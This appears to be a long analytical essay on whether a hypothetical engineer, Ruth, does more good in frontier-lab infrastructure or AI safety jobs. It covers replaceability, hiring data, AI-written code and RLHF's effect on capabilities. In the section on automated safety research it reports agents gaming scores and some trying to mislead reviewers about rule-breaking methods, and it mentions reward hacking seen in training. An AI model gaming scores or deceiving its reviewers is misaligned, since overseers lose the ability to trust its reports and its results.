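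But more fellowships mean more people looking for jobs, and supervisors are scarcer in jobs than in fellowships. MATS has moved to three fellowships a year, and SPAR grew from 46 projects in spring 2025 to more than 130 a year later. The new fellows will ease the shortage of supervisors only once some of them can supervise others, which may take years. Higher salaries could help sooner if they persuaded senior people to leave the labs. FAR.AI's top advertised salary for a research scientist is less than half the minimum salary for Ruth's infrastructure job, so the shortage of supervisors is partly due to a lack of money.

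How much Ruth would add therefore depends heavily on whether she would need a supervisor or could be one. If she takes a supervised place that someone nine-tenths as good would have filled, and that person then finds no other safety work, her eight hours a year shrink to about 48 minutes. If she can supervise two people who would otherwise have had no place, she can also count most of what they produce. After eight years in software she could probably supervise engineers straight away, but two co-written papers may not be enough for her to supervise research.

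### Why shared values may matter more in a safety job

In the infrastructure job, Ruth's manager could measure whether training had become faster. A runner-up with equal skill and no worries about AI would speed it up by about the same amount. Someone who chooses research questions has much more freedom, and two equally skilled people might make very different choices.

Suppose the nonprofit wants to make models more honest. Ruth might study why a lie detector stops working once developers train a model against it. The runner-up might try to raise scores on an existing honesty test. Both projects could be technically excellent, but the runner-up's would be quicker to publish and more useful to companies selling the model, and would reveal less about deliberate deception.

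A runner-up who shares Ruth's worries would also do more good elsewhere, which exactly cancelled the difference in the earlier example. That can't happen if the runner-up has nowhere else to go. If Ruth would do 10 units of work and the runner-up can't find another safety post, she adds 2 units when the runner-up would have chosen good questions and done 8, but 5 units when the runner-up would have chosen worse ones and done 5. The runner-up's values therefore matter more when supervised places are scarcer.

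Employers know this and try to test for it. MATS scored applicants on how they prioritised AI risks, and about 394 of them also took a test of research taste (*A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*). Other employers use cruder methods. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, five interviewees involved in hiring described questions about values that mainly tested whether applicants had been to the right events, joined the right programmes and learned the vocabulary. A runner-up who did well on those questions might care less about the risk than someone the employer rejected in the first round.

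Ruth also can't assume that she would choose better questions just because she is worried. The runner-up might be equally worried and have better judgement. The difference between them would probably be smaller in the safeguards job, where the company decides most of what its classifiers should catch, though Ruth would still have some influence over which weaknesses to investigate first. For the nonprofit job, she could list the projects she would pursue in her first year and ask the research lead how they differ from what other strong candidates proposed.

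## How hard frontier labs find it to replace an engineer

The harm Ruth would do in the infrastructure job, and the amount she would slow the lab by refusing it, depend partly on whom the lab would hire instead. 80,000 Hours doubts that replaceability excuses much. It argues that getting an offer is a reason to believe you would do the work better than the next candidate, even though hiring is imperfect. It also sees the companies' high salaries and fast hiring as signs of a substantial talent shortage. But it doesn't estimate how much better the chosen candidate would be, and a company can pay well and grow quickly for other reasons.

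### What hiring and pay can show

Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that in 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Anthropic then grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, a net gain of about 48 people a week, according to the stock-market filing cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. OpenAI planned to grow from around 4,500 to roughly 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Dear Hueman's *OpenAI Plans to Nearly Double Staff to 8,000* (2026). These figures are lower than the LinkedIn counts behind the earlier estimate of 20 minutes, so Ruth's average share of the labs' work is probably slightly more than 20 minutes. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams belong to much bigger companies, so their hiring is harder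 to follow from outside.

Not all of the new staff build AI systems. Epoch AI found that sales hiring had risen sharply at Anthropic and OpenAI over the past year.

We can't tell from the lab's fast growth whether it could easily replace Ruth. It may have plenty of good candidates and soon fill her post, or it may hire everyone who meets its standard, so that her refusal leaves it one engineer short. Growth is better evidence about what would happen to the runner-up, because an engineer who nearly got a job at one lab could probably get one at another lab that is growing this quickly.

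Job adverts give some idea of how long a post stays open. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* counts 954 active adverts at Anthropic in 2026 and 422 new ones a month. If the company took adverts down about as fast as it put them up, the average advert would stay up for 2.3 months. If Ruth had planned to stay three years, a gap of that length would leave the post empty for about 6% of the time. The estimate is rough because an advert doesn't always correspond to one hire, and the number of open adverts nearly doubled during the year. A lab with a runner-up waiting might have no gap.

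As with the safety posts, Ruth would learn little from the number of applicants unless the lab also published how many were good enough.

High pay suggests that suitable engineers are scarce across the whole market, but it doesn't show that Ruth is much better than the runner-up, who would probably have got an offer in the same salary range. Equity is even harder to interpret. Hill.com, a firm that tracks shareholdings in private companies, estimated that about 96% of Anthropic's employees held stock worth over $1 million at the price of its November flotation, according to Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*, citing CNN. Hill.com's founder said that joining early mattered far more than rank. A junior employee from 2023 or 2024 probably did much better than a senior one who arrived in early 2026, so these fortunes mostly reflect when people joined.

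Equity also affects how often jobs open up. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic had yet to recognise $23.7 billion of expense on restricted stock, which employees generally earn by staying. That is about $4.5 million per employee. Hill.com's founder said very few people leave.

Labs have made much larger bids for a few individuals. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. These bids suggest that labs think a few people are worth far more than whoever they could get instead, but they are weak evidence about Ruth because rival labs have probably never heard of her.

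### The gap between Ruth and the runner-up

Suppose 100 people apply for the infrastructure job and the lab scores them all using interviews and tests. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best will on average be about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean and the second best about 2.15, a gap of 0.36. If the scores predicted performance perfectly, Ruth would perform 0.36 standard deviations better than the runner-up. With a more realistic correlation of 0.4 between score and performance, the expected performance gap is 0.4 × 0.36, or about 0.14. The runner-up would then have roughly a 46% chance of being the better engineer.

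Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, estimated a correlation of 0.42 for structured interviews, the highest of any method they compared. The MATS selection results described earlier correspond to correlations of about 0.28 to 0.58.

To convert the gap into a difference in output, Ruth needs to know how much engineers' output varies. The table below gives the runner-up's expected output as a share of hers, with the top two scores set to their averages. The middle and last columns use different invented assumptions about how output varies. The middle column assumes that output is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 40% of the average applicant's output. The last column assumes a log-normal distribution in which the best applicant in a hundred produces about ten times as much as the median one, and the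 correlation there is with the logarithm of output.

| Correlation between score and performance | Runner-up's output, normal | Runner-up's output, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 97% | 90% |
| 0.40 | 96% | 87% |
| 0.58 | 95% | 81% |
| 1.00 | 93% | 70% |

Even when a few applicants are exceptional, the lab can't reliably tell which ones, so at a correlation of 0.4 the runner-up would do about 87% as much as Ruth. 80,000 Hours is therefore right that an offer is evidence of being better than the next person, but the difference it suggests is small.

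The answer changes if the lab knows beforehand who is exceptional. Any rival can check the record of someone who has led a famous training run, so her interview scores hardly matter. If she does ten times as much as the next best person available, the lab loses nine-tenths of the job's output when she turns it down. Labs presumably have people like her in mind when they offer $100 million. Ruth's record is good but probably not unique.

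As in the earlier simulation of large hiring rounds, Ruth's rank matters if the lab hires several people from the same pool. Suppose it hires ten and the correlation is 0.4. Ruth would then be expected to outperform the eleventh candidate by half a standard deviation if she ranked first, but by only about 0.02 standard deviations if she ranked tenth.

Because the runner-up is nearly as good as Ruth, Ruth's effect depends mostly on what the runner-up does if Ruth takes the job. Suppose Ruth would do ten units of harm in the infrastructure job, the runner-up would do 8.7, and the post would be empty 6% of the time without Ruth. By the earlier formula, Ruth adds about 1.8 units of harm if the runner-up leaves AI after losing the job to her, but 8.4 if the runner-up does seven units of harm at another lab. The larger figure is more plausible because the labs are all hiring. So even though one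 lab could easily replace Ruth, her joining may still give the labs as a group almost a whole extra engineer.

### People, computing power and review

An extra engineer speeds up a lab only if the lab is short of engineering labour. Anthropic's filing lists $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The half due by then comes to roughly $100 billion a year, or about $20 million a year for each current employee. Computing also requires power and land, and CRN's *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* includes a new head of energy, leasing and land, who came from the data-centre developer Stack Infrastructure.

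Ruth's job would be to get more out of the same chips, so a chip shortage would make her more useful to the lab. Much of Anthropic's computing power serves customers, but if she made a tenth of the total 0.01% more efficient, she would save about $1 million a year, more than the top of her salary range. So a small difference between her and the runner-up could still matter.

Code review may be another limit, now that AI systems write most of the code. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) in January that AI wrote 70% to 90% of its code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, uses the stricter measure of merged code and reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of what the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Mint reports that Claude was writing 90% of contributions by September.

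Each engineer also produced much more code over the same period. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the figure measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Mint puts the figure at 45 times for the third quarter. If the two figures count the same thing, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in three months, while revenue rose by 45%, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Revenue depends on much besides code, but it's hard to believe that engineers became five times as useful that quickly.

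Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck. It now has Claude check every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge it. In a retrospective test, the company found that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, leaving the rest for people to catch.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied code review at a mid-sized software company that wasn't a frontier lab. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged, and the company gave its engineers AI coding tools with no spending limits. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using the tools with that of colleagues whose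 AI use hadn't changed.

The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3. He et al. more conservatively estimate that the tools caused a 1.46-fold increase and that changes across the company caused the rest. Even that figure is uncertain, because the company didn't assign the tools at random. The median pull request nearly doubled in size, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

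The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew only by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. Automated reviewers covered 84%, up from 19%. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is mildly reassuring, though that measure wouldn't reveal security holes or code that nobody understands.

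So the company got past its review bottleneck partly by reviewing less. Open-source AI projects show signs of doing the same. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that people other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, though weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. For contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

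If Ruth's lab insisted on careful review, one more experienced engineer would let it merge more code. If it was willing to merge code that nobody had read, she might slow it slightly by reading some, and prevent some accidents. Her effect would then depend on her care as well as her speed, and careful engineers who worry about AI could do less harm than the runner-up even in a capabilities job. But the lab would be paying her to make training faster, so she would have to find time to review code.

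### Whether AI makes one more engineer worth less or more

AI systems can already do parts of the infrastructure job. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the code was to start with, and that nobody should expect such gains in real training. Claude also found the faulty setting in a routine upgrade that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally have taken two to three days.

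If Claude can do most of what Ruth would do, the lab loses less by leaving her post empty. It should also lose less by hiring the runner-up, who would have Claude too and so be closer to Ruth on any task where Claude does most of the work.

The opposite could happen on tasks that still need a person. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who adopted the full range of tools, up to agents that work unsupervised, made 180% more commits (saved changes to a codebase), but they worked on only 50% more projects and finished only 30% more releases. MIT Sloan notes that new apps also became more common without a matching rise in downloads.

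Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which people have to review, combine and release what the AI writes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so neither substitutes well for the other. In a standard production function with that elasticity, if the two start out equal and equally important, ten times as much AI-written code raises final output by only 26%, and unlimited code would raise it by barely more. The tenfold increase also makes extra human effort more valuable, because 10% more effort then raises output by 10%, compared with about 4.5% before.

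On that model, automation makes another engineer more valuable to the lab if she does work that AI can't, and it would also increase the harm she could do there. Anthropic's research staff think something like this is already happening. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of them, the median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. The company believes the true gain was somewhat lower, since people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up. If each engineer directs several times as much work, the lab loses several times as much output as before when it hires a runner-up who is 10% worse at directing it.

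Experience may affect how much developers gain from AI tools. *Who is using AI to code?*, a study of code from about 160,000 developers, found that experienced developers became more productive with AI tools and moved more readily into new kinds of software. But He et al. found similar gains across seniority levels, perhaps because everyone at their company had unlimited access to the tools and strong encouragement to use them.

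Hiring gives some evidence about which effect is stronger. Anthropic's headcount rose more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, while the share of its code written by Claude rose from almost none to 90%. A company that could easily replace engineers with AI might have hired fewer of them. But Anthropic hasn't said how many of the new employees were engineers, and its fast-growing revenue would have led it to hire more people anyway.

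All of this is likely to change during Ruth's career. Anthropic thinks humans still have an advantage in research taste and judgement, but that it is shrinking. It deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone down an unhelpful path, and asked several models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

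thezvi reads Anthropic's core business plan as getting AI systems to improve themselves, which the company says it must achieve to avoid losing to rivals. If that works, Anthropic expects the pace of progress to depend on computing power, with people mostly checking the results. An engineer who joined to speed up training would then have little left to speed up, though she might have done a lot to bring that moment closer.

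### Whether AI could replace safety researchers

The same tools could do some of the work in Ruth's safety offers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes automated researchers, built from Claude Opus 4.8, that worked on ten known problems, including deception, flattery of users and obedience to disguised harmful requests. All ten already have public tests. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one on a small model for about half an hour, and shared their scores. The rules barred them from using the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

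The best methods reduced all ten problems on a test that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in the field, to work on seven of the ten problems. Each researcher spent up to eight hours on an idea for one problem. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, not counting the chips, while one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200.

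Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The agents could test and improve their ideas, but each researcher had to submit one untested. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so luck probably inflated it. Researchers at frontier labs, with more time and better incentives, might have done better. Chen and Kirchner are also affiliated with Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in showing what Claude can do.

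A separate comparison is more worrying for a researcher who expects to be valued for her ideas. Chen and colleagues compared 30 new runs in which the agents started from the human ideas and developed them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. The problems were well studied, with plenty of published methods to adapt, which may be why the agents didn't need the human ideas.

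They also used Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had raised the early version's score on a set of simulated conversations and tasks to 65%. The version Anthropic released, after full alignment training, scored 72%. The score covered only the same ten problems, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

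An earlier Anthropic experiment had a similar pattern. Agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, and the agents closed 97% for about $18,000 in computing. But people had chosen the question and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

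Much of safety research has no reliable score to aim for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis and colleagues, argues that automated research could fail even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage it, because people can't easily check many of the tasks involved. The results might look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers confident in a model that isn't safe. Agents also sometimes cheat, which Chen and colleagues caught in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a method that broke the rules.

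Ruth's safeguards job is fairly similar to the problems the agents handled well. A classifier either catches known examples of misuse or misses them, so agents could try hundreds of variations and keep the best. She would be more useful finding kinds of misuse that nobody has written a test for yet. The nonprofit's question about lie detectors is much harder to score. An honest model and one that had merely learned to evade detection could both get excellent scores from the detector, so an agent told to raise the score could succeed by producing either.

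Chen and colleagues expect alignment to improve more slowly than capabilities as AI takes over research, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. If they are right, AI will take over the work of making training faster before it can be trusted with the nonprofit's questions, and Ruth will be harder to replace there.

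## How far safety work and engineering skill also advance capabilities

Ruth could turn down the infrastructure job and still speed up AI. She might join a safety team and later move to capabilities work. Other people might use her safety results to build stronger models. Or her work might make the lab's products safer and easier to sell, which would bring in money for the next model. A job can carry a high risk of one of these and a low risk of another, so she needs to assess each separately.

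### When the engineer moves to other work

Ruth's skills would be used for capabilities work if a lab had a capabilities job she could do, someone suggested she take it, and she agreed. Judging by the Anthropic vacancies described earlier, the move seems easy, since the infrastructure and safeguards jobs both need a strong programmer who understands how models learn. The two jobs differ mostly in the specialist knowledge they require, such as how an influence operation is spread across many conversations, or how to keep a large cluster of chips busy.

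80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for other roles during the application process. It names no companies and gives no numbers, so it's unclear how common this is. It also advises people who have already joined to watch for changes to their role, and to act if the work no longer has the effect they wanted.

Suppose Ruth plans to spend four years on safeguards and has a one-in-five chance of switching to capabilities work halfway through. On average, she would do 0.4 fewer years of safety work and 0.4 more years of capabilities work. At the earlier average of eight hours a year, the safety field would lose about 3.2 hours of effort. At 20 minutes a year, the labs would gain eight minutes. The lost safety work would therefore matter more than the added capabilities work, unless a minute of acceleration does far more harm than a minute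 of safety effort does good.

Staff also move in the other direction. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. The effort began in April, after the security team decided that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

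Those 150 engineers equal about 3% of the staff Anthropic had by the end of September. Their move supports the idea that engineering skills carry over in both directions. It is weaker evidence that a lab will keep people on safety work for long, since most of the teams went back within months. Some of the work also served the business, because customers want a reliable service and companies want to stop rivals from stealing their models.

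Ruth's managers at the nonprofit couldn't assign her to a pretraining run, but a lab could still hire her away at a much higher salary. How easily the lab could use her would depend on her past work. A scientist who has spent years running reinforcement learning experiments would suit many capabilities teams, more than one who mostly designs tests for deception. Engineers can generally move more easily because more teams need their skills.

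### When other people build on the result

Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how a safety result can end up in capabilities work. People compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its predictions as the reward for training the first model. Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defends that choice in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which he wrote soon after ChatGPT's release.

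He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people, perhaps with help from AI, to judge what a model does and train it to do what they judge to be good. He expected problems with this, since a model might learn to do things that only look good. But he thought researchers would struggle to study that problem, or to try cleverer methods, until someone had built the basic version. One cleverer method is debate, in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge, and it needs the same technical parts as RLHF. At the time, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to considered training on expensive human judgements impractical.

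The first project in 2017 went surprisingly well. A larger team then built a lot of infrastructure for training language models so it could apply the method to them, and finished its first such project in 2019. Christiano took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Some of his colleagues began using it in them, and their effort grew into a separate team. So within a few years OpenAI took the method from alignment research into its business, partly through the same people.

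It is less clear that RLHF made models more capable. In 80,000 Hours' survey, Expert 6 argues that aligning a language model makes it more useful without giving it a much better understanding of the world, an understanding many people see as a main source of the danger. Christiano similarly thought that RLHF did little for the abilities that matter most to risk. That view was easier to defend before OpenAI released o1, whose reasoning depended heavily on reinforcement learning. The rewards for that kind of training come largely from checking answers rather than from human preferences, but labs had already learned a lot about reinforcement learning on language models through RLHF. Some of RLHF's effect on capabilities may therefore have come later than either side of the early argument expected.

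Anthropic's attempts to stop its models cheating in training have probably both slowed and helped its capabilities work. In February 2026 the company rolled back three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after it saw signs of reward hacking, where a model finds ways to score well without doing the task. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. During that time it flagged over 10% of the tasks, for problems ranging from reward hacking to tasks that didn't work, and put the flagged tasks back only after fixing them. Both measures took time, but a model probably learns more from a working task than from a broken one, so an engineer who cared only about making Claude stronger would have wanted many of the same repairs.

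Interpretability advances capabilities less directly. Someone has to discover how part of a model works, someone else has to see how to make that part better or more efficient, and the improvement has to still work in a full-sized model. Expert 8 lists interpretability among the areas that plausibly advance both safety and capabilities. Interpretability also has uses that wouldn't make a model more capable. For example, Anthropic is using it to investigate how far its models understood that they had reached the real internet when they gained access to outside computers during tests.

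The nonprofit job may advance capabilities more than the safeguards job. Ruth's classifiers would protect one company's products, and the company would probably keep the details private, whereas any lab could read a paper from the nonprofit. If she found a training method that made models more honest, every lab could use it, as she would want, but it would also make their products more useful.

### When safer products bring in money

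An assistant that ignores instructions or invents facts is hard to sell. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment problems may directly hold back capabilities, because an uncontrollable system is of little use for automating research or serving customers. Someone who solves such a problem therefore also helps the lab advance capabilities. More people then use the product, investors put in more money, rivals respond, and the companies buy more chips and hire more engineers.

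A commenter on Christiano's post argued that RLHF had just done this. In the commenter's view, RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft that added about $10 billion of investment in AI. OpenAI could instead have trained a chatbot to imitate good example answers, but the commenter thought this would have taken much more work and given the company less control over controversial remarks, the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

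Christiano replied that ChatGPT became popular because OpenAI had trained it for conversation, made it easy to use and released it when few people had noticed how good language models already were. He thought training it to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. As evidence, he cited the real but modest differences he had seen between two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, trained without a reward model, and text-davinci-003, trained with one. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI may also have trained them on different data.

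Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, seemed to support the critic's case. It was often hostile to users in early 2023, and one outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Other commenters thought Microsoft might have trained it badly. Sydney could also search the web, which gave users another way to provoke it.

The two then quantified their disagreement. The commenter guessed that total investment in AI was $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion would add 2% to 5%. Christiano thought that increase could bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The commenter estimated 8 to 16 weeks, arguing that the new money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does,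 and that ChatGPT might have made the race much worse.

The midpoints of Christiano's and the commenter's estimates, 2.5 and 12 weeks, differ by a factor of about five. The two may also differ by about a factor of five on how much of ChatGPT's effect to credit to RLHF. The commenter credited it with at least half, or about six weeks. Christiano named no share, but if imitation would have worked nearly as well, a tenth might be fair, or less than two days.

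He also made what he called a wild guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models had perhaps sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI a few days closer. That would put him among the 100 people who had accelerated the field most. By the earlier estimate, three days is about fifty times as much as the average lab employee would speed up AI's arrival in four years of work. He still considered the harm small.

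Another commenter objected that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did no good either. Christiano answered that most work in science and engineering matters because it makes things happen sooner. His defence therefore depends on timing. He says his team built RLHF before it mattered commercially, so alignment researchers could start on the next steps, and that companies would have built it themselves once they needed it. The critic doubted that last claim, because hardly any other lab had its own version when ChatGPT came out. If the critic is right, alignment researchers and companies both got RLHF much sooner because of Christiano's team.

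Christiano also thought that without RLHF people would have underestimated AI for longer and then moved faster once they noticed. One reader asked why people couldn't choose not to rush at that point.

The same argument applies to Ruth's safeguards job, perhaps more strongly than to most safety research. Anthropic's generally released models have classifiers that block prohibited cyber activity, but Anthropic also provides Mythos 5 without those safeguards to a set of partners. If better classifiers let a lab sell a powerful model to everyone, Ruth's work would raise the lab's revenue. Expert 8 warns that even a pure gain in safety can be dangerous if it leads companies to deploy models they would otherwise consider too risky. But if the lab would have released the model anyway, with weaker classifiers, her work would reduce misuse and add little to sales. Ruth could ask the team whether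 it has ever delayed a launch.

FAR.AI is a nonprofit that sells no models, so its work earns the labs money only when they use its results. That could plausibly happen, because FAR.AI already works with developers such as OpenAI.

### What the benchmark studies measured

Some safety research might be capabilities research under another name. If so, models should score better on safety benchmarks just by becoming more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in 26 chat models in *Safetywashing*. They gave each model a single capabilities score, using the weighted combination of results on 12 capability tests that varied most between models. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the results. They then measured how closely the models' ranking by capabilities score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

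In the table, 100% means the rankings match exactly and 0% means they are unrelated. A negative figure means more capable models tend to be less safe on that test.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, as a way to study supervision of stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
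| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

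Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capabilities closely. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so MT-Bench, which measures roughly what RLHF trains for, behaves like one more capability test. A lab could raise its MT-Bench score by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The choice of metric also mattered. Ren and colleagues measured calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, in two ways, and the correlations with accuracy were 95.5% and 20.1%.

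These figures measure how safety scores change as models become more capable. Ruth can't use them to estimate how much safety work advances capabilities. A high correlation does suggest that larger models may solve a problem without her, and Ren and colleagues advise researchers to choose problems that will persist. Work on a problem with a negative correlation can still have spillover, since a lab that can stop jailbreaks can sell a stronger model. The study also left out interpretability because the field lacked established benchmarks, and the models it tested are now more than two years old.

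More recent studies suggest that the correlations depend heavily on details such as how a test is scored and which models are included. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four tests of agent safety on up to 22 models. One test, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. When the score gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, its correlation with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.71. When the score counted only the safe records that a model correctly called safe, the correlation was 0.16. The latter correlation had been 0.85 for the first nine models they tried, which is a reason for caution about Ren and colleagues' results from 26 models.

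A benchmark's safety label can also be misleading. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that tests with the same safety label often ranked models quite differently. BBQ-accuracy, often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model, agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests.

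Safety seems least correlated with capability on tests of what a model chooses to do, as opposed to what it knows. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily AI agents take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability. Ren and colleagues found a similar difference between ETHICS and sycophancy, but warned against assuming the distinction holds without measuring it.

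Comparing the same model before and after safety training is a more direct test of spillover. *ReSI* (2026) did this with a new training method on four models. On difficult science questions, three models did as well as before or better. Their scores on a broad knowledge test changed by between −0.9 and +2.3 percentage points. The fourth model's scores fell by more on both tests. All four became slightly worse at following instructions. Each comparison used a single run, so the small changes may be noise, but the method doesn't appear to make models much smarter. However, two models became more willing to answer harmless requests, which customers would like.

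### Deciding about mixed projects

Expert 2 thinks people in effective altruism are told too often to stick to the purer areas of safety. A complete solution to alignment will need some work that is closely tied to capabilities. Expert 2's main example is amplification, in which people use AI assistants to help them judge or carry out tasks too hard for them alone, then train a stronger system on the results. Making an assistant better at this also makes it a better assistant in general. Expert 2 still thinks the work is worth pursuing on balance, though without high confidence. Expert 7, who believes AGI is close, would accept some research that advances capabilities if the benefit were large enough, but would be sceptical of it by default.

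Expert 6 thinks the label "capabilities" is little help in judging whether a project does good, and suggests six questions to ask instead. The table gives guesses at the answers for Ruth's two safety offers, assuming she would work on lie detectors at the nonprofit.

| Question | Misuse classifiers | Research on lie detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Does it remove an obstacle to AGI, such as the cost of training? | Hardly | Hardly |
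| Will it lead others to invest more in capabilities, or in alignment? | In capabilities, if sales rise | In alignment, if it uncovers deception |
| Will it make growth around the time of AGI more gradual? | Perhaps slightly, if spending rises sooner | No clear effect |
| Does it make models more useful without making them more likely to be misaligned? | Yes | Yes, if they really become honest |
| Does it make new alignment research possible? | A little | Yes |
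| Who will use it, and how widely will they share it? | Mostly one lab | Anyone, after publication |

Expert 6 recommends discussing an alignment project with other people before starting it if it might also remove an obstacle to AGI. Most of those discussions should end with going ahead, because one project that isn't aimed at speeding up AI has little effect compared with the many that are. Keeping a result private can reduce the harm, but secrecy fails easily and also keeps the result from other alignment researchers. Students needn't worry much, since most of their projects affect little besides their own learning.

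### A break-even rule

All of this can go into one comparison. A piece of safety work is worth doing if:

**safety gain > days of acceleration × cost per day**

The safety benefit of a technique and the harm from bringing AGI closer should be measured in the same unit, such as percentage points of extinction risk, and both should exclude whatever would have happened anyway. Suppose again that AGI arriving a year sooner adds one percentage point to the risk, so each day adds about 0.0027 points. If RLHF brought AGI two days closer, it was worth developing as long as it lowered the risk by more than about 0.005 points. If it brought AGI six weeks closer, the threshold rises to about 0.12 points.

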